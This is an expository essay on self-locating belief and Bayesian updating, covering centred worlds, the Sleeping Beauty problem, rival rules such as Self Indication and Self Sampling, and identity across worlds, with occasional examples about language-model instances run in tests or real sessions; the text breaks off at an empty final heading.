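# Self-locating evidence and identity across possible worlds in rational updating by AI systems

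## Beliefs about one's own place in the world, and why the standard rule of updating does not fit them

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, such as "I am in Lisbon" or "it is Monday". "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" instead expresses a belief about what the world is like, which is true or false regardless of who holds it or when. Philosophers first drew this distinction to work out what a belief is. It later became a problem for Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence, because the theory's usual rule works for beliefs about the world but fails for self-locating ones.

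An AI system can face the problem in a fairly pure form. A large language model is a program whose output depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, and they do not change in ordinary use. The output also depends on the context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment and does vary. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. An instance is one run of the model on one context. A company can run thousands of instances at once from the same weights, and no instance has access to another's context unless someone passes it the text.

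If one such instance has something that functions as degrees of belief, it could know that its developer runs the model both in tests and in real sessions with customers. It could even know that there is one test for every nine real sessions. It can be certain of these facts about the world without knowing whether its current session is a test. More facts of this kind may not help. If the instance had a complete log of the week's sessions with every test labelled, and two entries matched its own context word for word but only one was a test, it still couldn't tell whether it was in the test.

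### Is self-locating belief a separate kind?

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with "John Perry" leaves his stopping unexplained unless we add that he believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Other descriptions have the same problem. If he thinks of the culprit as the only bearded philosopher in the store, he will stop only if he also believes that he is that philosopher. The word "now" is just as hard to replace. A professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets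 up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who inhabit the same world and, by stipulation, know every truth about it. They therefore can't be missing a fact about the world, as one might still suspect Perry was. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If this is possible, each god lacks something other than a truth about the world.

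A good deal hangs on that "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that cases of ignorance have to be strange in order to work, since anyone who knows a description that fits himself alone can use ordinary information to find out where he is, and it is natural to distrust intuitions about cases that strange. Its authors see an advantage in cases where two people share their beliefs about the world and act differently. A bear attacks John while David looks on. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. (For language models the strange cases are less remote, since an evaluator can copy the text of a real session and give it to a second instance.)

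Lewis also gives an example about choice. An amnesiac lost in a library has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He knows that there is an amnesiac in each library. Suppose that both men go down. One gets out and the other does not, so a complete description of the world does not settle whether going down is good for him. A theory of rational choice therefore has to distinguish between possibilities within a single world, such as being the man at Stanford and being the man at Harvard.

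Sceptics reply that self-locating beliefs raise no new problem. Stokke distinguishes two claims they attack, that self-locating thoughts are necessary for intentional action and that such thoughts force a change in the orthodox theory of belief. Magidor disputes the second, above all Lewis's version of it, which she calls a myth. Cappelen and Dever reject both in their book *The Inessential Indexical*. Against the second claim, they rewrite Perry's story without the first person. A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, keeps passing Superman in the aisle, and changes course on learning that they are the same man. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument is that Perry has shown only that one cannot replace "I" with another term in an explanation of action and keep the explanation true, and that the same holds for names.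 This is Frege's old puzzle about how someone can believe something about a man under one name but not under another, and whatever solves it should also account for "I".

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, describe their strategy as explaining action without citing any indexical attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* gives their central case, in which François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, with his name wherever one would expect "I". A bystander with the same beliefs and desires does not duck, they say, because only François can move François's body.

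The appeal to ability does not seem to answer Perry's point. A François with amnesia, who believes that François is about to be shot but thinks he himself is somebody else, is just as able to duck but sees no reason to. The appeal to Frege is stronger but may still fall short. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber argue that the two puzzles challenge different assumptions. Frege's puzzle challenges the view that the content of a belief depends only on what the belief refers to, while the self-locating puzzle challenges the view that believers can share contents whose truth never varies. In Perry's example, the madman Heimson thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", just as David Hume did. There is a good sense in which the two believe alike, yet Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, and finer distinctions between names do not explain how that can be.

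We can leave much of this unsettled when asking how to update beliefs. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, observes that the difficulty arises on any theory that can represent the belief that one is a certain individual at a certain time, whatever the content of that belief is under the theory.

### Centred worlds

Perry's remedy was to distinguish what a person believes from the state through which he believes it. All the shoppers ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, though each believes something about a different person. Lewis instead changed the objects of belief, and most work on updating follows him. On the orthodox view, a belief picks out a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. Lewis replaced these worlds with positions inside them, called centred worlds. A centred world, usually written ⟨w, t, i⟩, consists of a possible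 world w and a time t and individual i in that world. The time and individual are its centre.

He credits the device to Quine, who wanted to say what a cat hopes for when a dog is chasing it towards a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on the roof and one in the dog's jaws. We can't say whether the cat wants or fears such a world until we mark one of the two cats as its centre. The cat wants the world centred on the cat on the roof, and fears the same world centred on the cat in the dog's jaws.

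On this picture, a belief corresponds to a set of centred worlds. A non-indexical belief can be stated without "I", "here", "now" or "this", and its set contains either all or none of the centres of each world. The set for a self-locating belief contains some but not all of the centres of at least one world. A centre is live for an agent if it fits the agent's total evidence.

Suppose that two worlds fit the evidence of the instance that wonders about its session. In world A, the developer has run this exact context twice, once as a test and once for a customer. In world B, the developer has run it once, for a customer. The instance could then be at any of three centres: the test in A, the customer session in A, or the customer session in B. "The developer ran this context twice" is true at both centres in A and false in B. Its truth depends only on which world is actual, so it is non-indexical.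 "This is a test" is true at one centre in A and false at the other, so it is indexical.

### Conditionalization and lost certainties

Bayesians represent an agent's opinions by a credence function, cr, which assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the laws of probability. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing it. If e is everything that the agent has just learned, then for any hypothesis H:

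cr_new(H) = cr(H | e) = cr(H and e) / cr(e), provided that cr(e) is greater than 0.

The agent assigns probability zero to every world that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios, until they sum to 1. If three worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, evidence that excludes the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs* (Meacham, 2006) stresses that an agent who updates this way can lose possibilities but never gain them.

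The rule therefore makes certainties permanent. If cr(H) = 1, then H is false only in worlds with zero credence, so cr(H and e) equals cr(e), and the fraction is 1 for any e with nonzero credence. This does little harm when the belief is about the atomic number of lead, but it causes trouble when the belief is about the current date. For example, someone might watch a reliable calendar clock through the last minute of 31 January. At 11.59 p.m. she is certain that it is January. At midnight she ought to be certain that it is February, but the rule cannot produce that change. If her evidence is that it is now February, she gave that evidence a credence of 0 a minute ago, so the formula divides by zero. If her evidence is something she had thought possible, such as the sound of a car outside, the formula still gives January a credence of 1. She has forgotten nothing and made no mistake at 11.59,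 since her belief was true then and became false only because time passed.

Jeffrey conditionalization, the obvious way to weaken the rule, does not help. It covers experiences that shift an agent's credences without making her certain of anything, by averaging her old conditional credences with new weights. If she was already certain of something, the conditional credences being averaged are all one, so she stays certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Kim that this rule fails just as badly.

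Lewis said that replacing worlds with centred worlds would change decision theory "very little". This is true of credences at a single moment, which can be spread over centred worlds as easily as over worlds, but not of how credences change over time, as he later acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose that at 9.00 an agent watching a clock divides her credence between two centred worlds, world A at 9.00 and world B at 9.00. At 9.01 she has ruled out both, and her credence must be divided between A at 9.01 and B at 9.01. If the clock gives her no evidence about which world she is in, she should presumably carry her old credences over, but conditionalization has no step that does this. Most writers conclude that the rule needs amending or supplementing, though their proposals differ considerably. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, is more conservative and argues that a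 natural extension of conditionalization keeps everything essential to it.

### Identity across worlds

Some proposed repairs use beliefs about particular things, such as the belief that it rains on *that* day, which the agent can hold both on the day and afterwards. Stalnaker favours a repair of this kind but concedes that it involves a commitment about identity across worlds, which holds when an individual in one possible world is the same individual as one in another.

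In one possible world, twins have lived lives that match in every detail until this morning, when Ann wakes in a red room and Beth wakes in a blue room. The names are only our labels, and nobody in the story uses them. A second possible world has the same rooms, histories and thoughts in each room, but Beth is in the red room and Ann is in the blue one. The two worlds match in every quality, so any description that names no one, such as "Someone with such a history wakes in a red room", is true in both worlds or in neither. If the worlds differ at all, they differ only in which twin is in which room.

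Philosophers who accept such differences hold a view called haecceitism. They think that being Ann involves something beyond having all of Ann's qualities, so it makes sense to ask where Ann herself is in the second world. If there are no such differences, the two descriptions are of the same possibility. Lewis assumed that each person inhabits only one world, and that other worlds contain at most counterparts, people who resemble that person closely enough. The degree of resemblance required is partly vague and varies with the context of discussion.

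Lewis argues that haecceitism does not explain self-locating ignorance away. A haecceitist might say that the god on the tallest mountain does lack a fact about the world, because he does not know whether he lives in the actual world or in one where the gods have traded places. Lewis grants the extra world for the sake of argument, but a god who is told which of the two worlds is his still does not know which of its two mountains he lives on. In the same way, a twin could know that Ann is in the red room and not know that she is Ann.

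Accepting or denying haecceitism can still affect what counts as evidence. If Ann knows that she is Ann and sees red walls, a haecceitist will say she has ruled out a world, while someone who denies haecceitism will say there was no second world to rule out. But it is far from obvious that this disagreement ever affects a belief anyone would care about, such as how a coin landed.

### Sleeping Beauty

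People usually test their rules for updating such beliefs on the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of having woken, and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? And what should it become if the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday?

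Thirders, who follow Adam Elga, give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking and 1/2 on learning that it is Monday. Halfers, who follow Lewis, say 1/2 and then 2/3. Double halfers say 1/2 both times, and Meacham's own account belongs with them. The three camps disagree about how beliefs about what the world is like (how the coin landed) and beliefs about where Beauty is in it (what day it is) should bear on each other. A model's instances are in much the same position as Beauty when a developer runs a context once or twice depending on a fact the model doesn't know.

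Any rule that replaces conditionalization has to connect an agent's credences across times and across worlds. Must it refer to identity across worlds, or are qualitative descriptions, which name no particular individual, enough? Should an agent that learns where or when it is also change its beliefs about the world? What changes when the agent is a language model? Any rule that links earlier credences to later ones presupposes an answer to whose credences they are. This is easy to answer for Beauty but harder for language models, because many instances can share the same weights without any of them remembering what another has read.

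## The view that updating needs only qualitative descriptions

The woman watching the calendar clock has a problem at midnight because conditionalization starts from what she believed a minute earlier, when she was certain that it was January. She could instead use a standing assessment of how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis, and at each moment apply it to all the evidence she has then. At 11.59 her evidence includes a clock that shows 31 January, and at midnight it includes a clock that shows 1 February. This calculation doesn't use her earlier certainty, so she doesn't have to undo it.

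Philosophers call the standing assessment an ur-prior. If ur is this function and E is the agent's total evidence at present, then for any hypothesis H about the world:

cr_now(H) = ur(H | E)

An agent who only gathers facts about the world and never forgets one gets the same results from conditionalizing her ur-prior on her total evidence as from ordinary conditionalization. If she learns A and later B, both methods give her a credence of ur(H | A and B) in H. They differ when some of her evidence goes out of date or she loses it, because she then conditionalizes her ur-prior on evidence that no longer includes the old item.

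This handles evidence about the world but not evidence about oneself, which Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) address in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. They assign prior probabilities to possible worlds described in purely qualitative terms, treat evidence as a property that the agent has, and compare rules for deriving new credences from the priors and the evidence. Their approach makes a strong case for doing without identity across worlds, because it never identifies an individual in one world with an individual in another.

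They stress that nobody ever held the ur-prior as an opinion. It is neutral even about whether life exists, and it is hard to imagine an agent with so little evidence that it would be neutral about that. They suggest modeling the ur-prior's values on physical chances, and allow that the exact values may be vague or partly subjective.

### Evidence as a property

Any sentence that uses only "I", "now" and qualitative vocabulary can take the form "I am now F", where F is a property. Someone who sees black walls has the evidence "I am now in a black room", so F is the property of being in a black room. We can represent this property by the set of all centres, in all the worlds under consideration, at which someone is in a black room. If that is the agent's total evidence, her live centres are exactly the centres in that set. Ordinary evidence about the world can take the same form, since someone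 who learns that lead is dense gains as evidence the property of being such that lead is dense.

Two people who say "I am in a black room" have the same property, whether or not they believe the same proposition. The account therefore does not depend on whether Lewis or his critics are right about what such beliefs are.

The twins in the red and blue rooms are no longer a problem, because both arrangements count as one world with two centres. Ann sees red walls and knows her own history, and exactly one centre fits that evidence. She can work out her credence in any qualitative hypothesis without asking where she would have been if the twins had swapped rooms.

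Another reason to keep names out of the prior is that they make its values easy to get wrong. Knowing the chance that a thing has a property does not tell us what prior probability to give a sentence that names the thing. Suppose there are either one or two universes, labelled One and Two on the outside where no inhabitant can see, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of containing life. In an example from Isaacs and colleagues, someone introduces the name "Beta" for Universe One if it contains life or is the only universe, and for Universe Two otherwise. Suppose Beta is in fact Universe One, which had a 1 in 10 chance of containing life. If there are two universes, the probability of "Beta contains life" is still 0.19, because the sentence is true whenever either universe contains life.

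One might doubt that a purely qualitative prior can express everything we need, such as the idea that several universes develop independently. The natural way to express this is to say that Universe One has the same chances whatever Universe Two is like, which assumes that we can pick out Universe One in different worlds. Isaacs and colleagues avoid this assumption by counting arrangements. With two fair dice, "one five and one six" has probability 2/36 and "two sixes" has 1/36, because a five and a six can come up in two ways. They use the same arithmetic to assign probabilities to qualitative descriptions of whole multiverses. The factor of two does require the dice to be distinct individuals within a world, but it does not require either die to be identical with a die in another world.

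### Three rules for using the evidence

Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules for getting from the prior and the live centres to new credences, and illustrate them with a small example. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains three people, two in black rooms and one in a white room. Each world has a prior probability of 1/3, and you find yourself in a black room. World 2 has no live centre, so you can rule it out, and the rules differ only in how they divide your credence between worlds 1 and 3.

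Compartmentalized Conditionalization divides each world's prior evenly among its live centres, gives dead centres zero, and scales everything up until the total is 1. The live centre in world 1 gets 1/3 and the two in world 3 get 1/6 each. These add up to 2/3, so scaling up brings each world to 1/2. For hypotheses about the world, the result is the same as conditionalizing on "someone is in a black room", which is true in both worlds, so it makes no difference that you are the one in the room.

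Self Indication gives every centre the full prior of its world, sets the centres ruled out by the evidence to zero, and rescales. All five centres start at 1/3. Ruling out the two people in white rooms leaves one centre in world 1 and two in world 3, each still at 1/3. World 1 therefore ends with 1/3 and world 3 with 2/3, because world 3 has a second person in a black room.

Self Sampling first divides each world's prior equally among all its centres, including those your evidence rules out. The person in world 1 gets 1/3, and the three people in world 3 get 1/9 each. It then sets the shares of people in white rooms to zero, which leaves 1/3 in world 1 and 2/9 in world 3. After rescaling, world 1 has 3/5 and world 3 has 2/5. World 3 ends up with less because one of its three people lacks your evidence, so his share of the prior is eliminated.

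We can also get these results by multiplying each world's prior by a weight and rescaling:

| Rule | Weight of a world | Weights of worlds 1, 2, 3 | Final credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1 if it has a live centre, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Self Indication | Number of live centres | 1, 0, 2 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| Self Sampling | Live centres as a share of all centres | 1, 0, 2/3 | 3/5, 0, 2/5 |

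All three then divide a world's final credence evenly among its live centres. None of the weights depends on whether the person in world 1 also exists in world 3, so every number in the table would stay the same if we shuffled the inhabitants or replaced them with other people who have the same qualities.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives the double halfer's answers and Self Indication gives the thirder's. Self Sampling gives Lewis's answers if Beauty's own awakenings are the only centres that count.

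Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, finds a similar split using tools from computer science. In his framework, a run is one complete way in which a system could develop, and a point is a run together with a time. The agent cannot tell apart points at which it has the same information. Halpern first assigns probabilities to runs, then considers two ways of extending them to points, one of which gives heads 1/2 and the other 1/3. He attributes the difficulty to the agent's ignorance of the time, while others had attributed it to the drug. It would also arise for someone who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing, and who learns that the experiment is over after one round if the coin lands heads and after two if it lands tails.

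Because Self Sampling counts dead centres, it faces a problem that the other two rules avoid, which is deciding what qualifies as a centre. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers do. Suppose the white room in world 3 also holds 97 ants. If ants count, world 3 has 100 centres, of which only 2 are live, and your credence in world 1 rises from 60 to about 98 per cent. It seems absurd that your credence about how many people are in black rooms should depend on whether ants count. The choice also matters in Beauty's case. Radford Neal, a statistician, points out that if everyone else's awakenings count along with hers, Self Sampling gives heads a probability of about 1/3.

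Self Sampling also favours worlds with few centres over worlds with many when only one centre in each world fits the evidence. This leads to the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out soon. Compartmentalized Conditionalization also has few defenders, partly because it implies that there is no evidence in a case with coloured lights where there plainly seems to be some. Isaacs and colleagues say that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections.

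### Why detail matters

The gap between Compartmentalized Conditionalization and Self Indication depends on how little the people in these examples know. Someone whose total evidence is "I am in a black room" has no memories, no body and no thoughts about the colour. Real evidence is much richer, and with rich enough evidence the two rules nearly agree.

Neal (2006) bases a method on this view in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Under this method, one conditions on everything one knows, including every memory, but only in the form "someone has all these memories", which leaves out the fact that the memories are one's own. For hypotheses about the world, this is Compartmentalized Conditionalization applied to fully detailed evidence.

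His example is an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject sits alone and tosses a fair coin three times. You are a subject, and you get heads, tails, tails. What should you now think about the number of subjects?

Suppose you condition only on "some subject got heads, tails, tails". With n subjects, the probability of this is 1 − (7/8)^n. The probability that you are the only subject then falls from 0.05 to 0.0093, and the probability that there are 20 rises to 0.0690. Neal thinks these figures are wrong for two reasons. You had to get some sequence, so getting this one should not change your beliefs about the number of subjects. But your being recruited at all should raise the probability of a large number, and by more than this.

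He then adds back the detail that the subject who got heads, tails, tails also has your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding. Let e be the minute probability that any given subject has all these features. The probability that a given subject has them and gets your sequence is e/8, and with n subjects the probability that at least one does is almost exactly ne/8. The unknown e cancels, and the probability of n subjects is n/210, which runs from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.0952 for twenty. A calculation that does use the fact that *you* were recruited, from a pool of fixed size, gives the same answer, so updating on "someone got this sequence" fails only when the description of that person leaves out too much detail.

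The approximation comes from a short piece of algebra. If each of n centres independently has a probability e of matching your evidence, then

P(at least one matches) = 1 − (1 − e)^n ≈ ne, when ne is much smaller than 1.

The left-hand side matters for Compartmentalized Conditionalization, because that rule weights a world only by whether it has a live centre. The right-hand side, the expected number of live centres, matters for Self Indication. When matches are rare, hardly any world contains two, and both rules give a world with at most one live centre the same weight, 0 or 1.

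In Beauty's case, suppose each awakening has its own small details, such as her heart rate or the direction in which a fly crawls up or down the wall. Let e be the probability that a given awakening has exactly the details she now observes. Applying Compartmentalized Conditionalization, she gets:

| Probability e of a match | Someone matches, if heads | Someone matches, if tails | Credence in heads |
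|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no detail) | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.400 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.345 |
| 1/1000 | 0.001 | 0.001999 | 0.333 |

So the rule at first gives the double halfer's answer, but shifts to the thirder's as Beauty notices more about her room, because tails gives two chances for her exact experience to occur and heads gives one.

The slide seems to count against Compartmentalized Conditionalization as a general rule. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case that corresponds to the second row of the table. There is either one person in a black room or two people in separate black rooms, with equal probability, and each person tosses a coin and looks at it. Under this rule, a person should have credence 1/2 in being alone before she looks and 2/5 afterward, whichever way her coin landed. She knows in advance that her credence will fall, so she could apparently lower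 it now. A defender of Neal's method can reply that no real person is ever in the position described in the first row. Anyone with a lifetime of memories is already near the bottom of the table before she looks at the coin, and one more toss makes almost no difference to her credence.

The reply depends on the details varying from one centre to another. Neal says that two awakenings with identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle, which may be right about people. But a developer can run a language model twice on the same context, giving both instances exactly the same text. If the second instance matches whenever the first does, the second run does not raise the probability that someone matches, however long the text is. For such instances, Compartmentalized Conditionalization and Self Indication still differ by a factor of two.

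Detailed descriptions also allow ordinary scientific observations to count as evidence. Suppose an instrument gives a false reading once in a billion uses, and people on many billions of planets use one. "Someone got this reading" is then close to certain whether or not the reading is true, so it is almost no evidence that the reading is true. But "someone with all my memories got this reading" is about a billion times more probable if the reading is true, unless the universe is so large that it contains many people with my memories.

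Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be before we should expect anyone to have a double with the same memories. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores just one bit, there are around 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. On generous assumptions, he puts the number of observers in the visible universe at 10^42. The whole universe would therefore have to be vastly larger than the part we can see.

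### Ordinary evidence and large worlds

The same arithmetic has the unwelcome consequence that nearly everything I learn is evidence that the world is big, because a bigger world gives my exact evidence more chances to occur.

Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with Borges's story of a library that contains every possible 410-page book in a certain format. There are well over 10^4000 such books. Suppose there is either a single universe or a multiverse of 10^100 universes that develop independently. The multiverse has a prior probability of one in a million. Each universe is at most a quadrillion light years across and a quadrillion years old, and has room for fewer than 10^150 different books. You pick up one of the many books that look like random letters and read it.

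If we treat your evidence as "someone reads a book with this text", it is extremely improbable on either hypothesis. But it is nearly 10^100 times more probable in the multiverse, where there are that many more chances for the book to exist. Reading the book therefore moves the odds from a million to one against the multiverse to about 10^94 to one in its favour.

A 410-page history of the Napoleonic Wars would serve as well as the gibberish, since the probability that a single universe contains those exact words in that order is still far below one in 10^100. A piece of music or a sandwich would also serve, if one attends to it closely enough.

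The effect always goes in the same direction because evidence against a large world would have to show that something exists nowhere, and we can only observe our surroundings. We can see that there are brown horses, but if we see no blue ones, we learn only that there are none nearby. Our evidence is therefore true in any world that contains a copy of our surroundings, whatever else that world contains, so adding more universes can only raise the probability of our evidence.

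Another example compares the rules. There is either one universe, with probability 2/3, or four, with probability 1/3. Each universe is a room with one occupant, and each room is equally likely to be black, white, red or green. You see black walls. Compartmentalized Conditionalization raises the odds of four universes by a factor of about 2.7, because the probability that at least one room is black is 1/4 with one universe and about 0.68 with four. With a million possible colours, the factor would be almost exactly 4. Self Indication gives a factor of 4 however many colours there are, because it counts occupants. Self Sampling gives a factor of 1, because one should expect a quarter of the rooms to be black in either case.

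Self Sampling thus avoids the problem in this example, though it still faces the objections from the ants and the Doomsday argument. It does not avoid the problem in every case. If each universe has only a 1 in 10 chance of having an occupant, it is more likely that someone exists with four universes than with one, so even Self Sampling raises the odds of the larger world by a factor of about 3.4.

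Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment shows how strange the consequences of preferring larger worlds can be. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many intelligent species as the other. A philosopher who follows Self Indication is practically certain that the theory with more species is true. She would remain certain despite almost any experimental evidence against it, since the probability that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is surely greater than one in a trillion.

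Isaacs and colleagues, who defend the view, do not claim to be happy with such verdicts, but they deny that unhappiness with them should decide the matter. Defenders also argue that, loosely speaking, the more people there are, the more likely it is that you would be one of them, so your existence is some evidence that there are many.

Neal also argues that some of these conclusions are correct. Suppose one theory puts planets like Earth all over the galaxy and another puts them in only a tenth of it. On his method, we should favour the first by ten to one as long as we do not know where in the galaxy we are. To defend this result, which may look presumptuous, he imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, in the same numbers on both theories. Those in our Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet, which they had no special reason to expect. The discovery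 is ten times more probable on the first theory, so by ordinary reasoning they come to favour that theory by ten to one. Once we have talked to them and shared all our evidence, it would be odd for us to disagree with them. If we later find that the Sun lies in the tenth of the galaxy where the second theory puts such planets, they and we will both return to even odds.

The argument is persuasive, but it works only for theories about how *densely* observers occur in a universe of a given size. If the theories differ about the size of the universe, one of them also implies more beings in the stars, who have the same puzzle as we do. Neal responds to this case by doubting the priors. We have some basis for judging theories about where eels spawn, but evolution has given us no reliable sense of whether space is more likely to be a small sphere or a vast torus. This doubt is reasonable, but it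 does not support confidence in the larger universe, because if we have no basis for the prior, we have no basis for what we calculate from it.

He also argues that in practice the preference for more observers has a limit. You remember an empty sky, so for someone with your memories to exist, life must arise without another species arriving first or making itself known. Let p be the probability that someone like you arises if nobody interferes, and let kp be the expected number of species that would interfere. The probability that you exist is then about p × exp(−kp), which is greatest when p = 1/k. Beyond that point, more abundant life counts against a theory. This limit too applies to density, so it doesn't change the trillion-fold preference for larger universes.

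If the universe is infinite, the method fails. Someone with your exact memories then exists whatever else is true, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing, and no observation is evidence for anything. Neal advises ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life, in the hope that a better theory will remove it. Self Indication and Self Sampling do not help, since both require counting centres and taking proportions, and neither operation makes obvious sense with infinitely many centres. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and it remains open. The gap is serious because many current theories of the early universe imply that space is infinite.

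### Priors over centred worlds

If beliefs are about centred worlds, as Lewis held, one might assign prior probabilities directly to centred worlds. The agent then updates by conditionalizing on her total evidence, "I am F", and needs no special rule. The difficulty is in setting the prior, which now has to include the probability of being one person or another in each world.

In an appendix, Isaacs and colleagues show how obscure such probabilities are. Someone draws one of three cards at random to determine whether there will be no people, one person or two people, so each outcome has probability 1/3. The draw does not fix the prior probability of "there is exactly one person, and it is me". We also need a probability for "there is exactly one person, and it isn't me", and we must give some prior probability to there being no people.

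Their solution is to add a null centre to every world, which stands for not being an agent. Each of the three rules then becomes a recipe for dividing a world's prior among its centres:

- For Self Sampling, divide it evenly among the people in that world, and leave the null centre nothing unless the world is empty.
- For Self Indication, find the largest number of people in any world, N, and give each person 1/N of the prior of the world that he or she is in. Whatever is left goes to the null centre.
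- For Compartmentalized Conditionalization, divide it evenly among all the kinds of evidence that anyone in any world could have, and then among the people in that world who have each kind. The share for any kind that nobody there has goes to the null centre.

In the three-room example, the largest population is 3. Under Self Indication the one person in world 1 gets a third of that world's 1/3, or 1/9, and the null centre gets 2/9. In world 3 each of the three people gets 1/9. Conditionalizing on "I am in a black room" leaves 1/9 in world 1 and 2/9 in world 3, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3 as before. Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization there are two kinds of evidence, black walls and white walls, so half of each world's prior is set aside for people who see black walls. That comes to 1/6 in world 1 and 1/6 in world 3, and the result is again 1/2 each. (The recipe for Compartmentalized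 Conditionalization requires evidence to sort centres into kinds that do not overlap, which some theories of evidence deny.)

This version usefully makes the assumptions explicit. Self Indication amounts to the view that one might easily not have existed, and that this was more likely in worlds with fewer people. Self Sampling amounts to the view that one was bound to be someone in any world with people in it. Stated this way, neither seems obvious, and it is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them.

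The thought "I might not have existed" does not require identity across worlds, although it sounds like a remark about a particular person. A centre marks only a position in a world, described by its qualities. The prior assigns a probability to being in that position, without adding that whoever occupies it is identical with someone in another world. Isaacs and colleagues note that the possibilities in question are ones the ur-prior leaves open, which need not be ways that a given individual could really have been.

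Neal considers adding identity to the evidence. Suppose each awakening of Beauty has an essence that no other awakening shares, and she somehow knows which essence is hers. She could then condition on the existence of an awakening with this essence and all her present memories. A second awakening would have a different essence, so it would not give her evidence a second chance to occur, and the probability of heads would return to 1/2. Neal finds the essences contrived. The answer of 1/2 also depends on Beauty assuming that an awakening with her essence was just as likely to exist if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. If two awakenings made it twice as likely that one of them would be hers, the probability of heads would again be 1/3.

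## The view that updating must track the same individual across worlds

Under a qualitative rule, when Ann sees red walls, her evidence is only that someone with her history is in a red room. Some philosophers think this restatement can leave out the part that matters. On their view, evidence is often about a particular thing, such as this room or this universe, and its force depends on how likely that thing was to be this way on each hypothesis. To work this out, we have to identify the same thing in other possible worlds, including those where it is different and those where nobody is there to observe it.

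### Hacking's dice and White's name for our universe

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a case in which an onlooker asks a gambler whether the coming roll of two dice is the first of the night or one of many. The gambler asks to see the roll before he bets. It is a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been quite a few rolls. This would be good reasoning if he had heard only that somebody rolled a double six at some point tonight, because the probability of that is 1/36 with one roll and about 0.94 with a hundred. But he knows that the double six came up on this roll, and the probability of that is 1/36 however many rolls came before.

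Hacking was criticizing an argument in cosmology. The laws of physics contain constants that seem to need very precise values for life to be possible, and nothing in the laws explains why they have those values. A universe with such values is called fine-tuned for life. If there is only one universe, this looks like a remarkable accident, but if there are a huge number with different constants, some of them are almost certain to have life. Many physicists and philosophers therefore take fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse. Hacking thought they were making the gambler's mistake, since extra universes make it more likely that some universe has life, but not that this one does.

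White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, turned the analogy into an argument. He calls our universe α and uses the name rigidly, so it refers to the same universe in every possible world where that universe exists, whether or not it has life there. If each universe gets its constants at random, independently of the others, and has probability p of getting constants that allow life, then the probability that α gets such constants is p whether α is the only universe or there are a billion others. The fact that α has life therefore favours neither the hypothesis that there is one universe nor the hypothesis that there are many.

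White argues that we can't set aside a specific piece of evidence and reason from a weaker one that follows from it. So we can't appeal to the fact that some universe has life, even if that fact favours a multiverse. Suppose I feel sick this morning and wonder whether Adam got drunk last night. If I had heard only that someone was sick, that might be some evidence about Adam. But I know that the sick person is me, which has nothing to do with Adam's drinking. Isaacs and colleagues accept this point and dispute only White's further claim that the specific evidence about α has no bearing on the number of universes.

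The argument depends on identity across worlds at every step, because it concerns how α itself might have turned out, and it assumes that α could have existed with different constants. Someone might hold instead that a universe's constants are part of what makes it that universe. In that case α could not have existed without life-permitting constants, and chance determined which universes would exist, not what α would be like. More universes would then give α more chances to exist.

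### Ignorance of who one is as ignorance of the world

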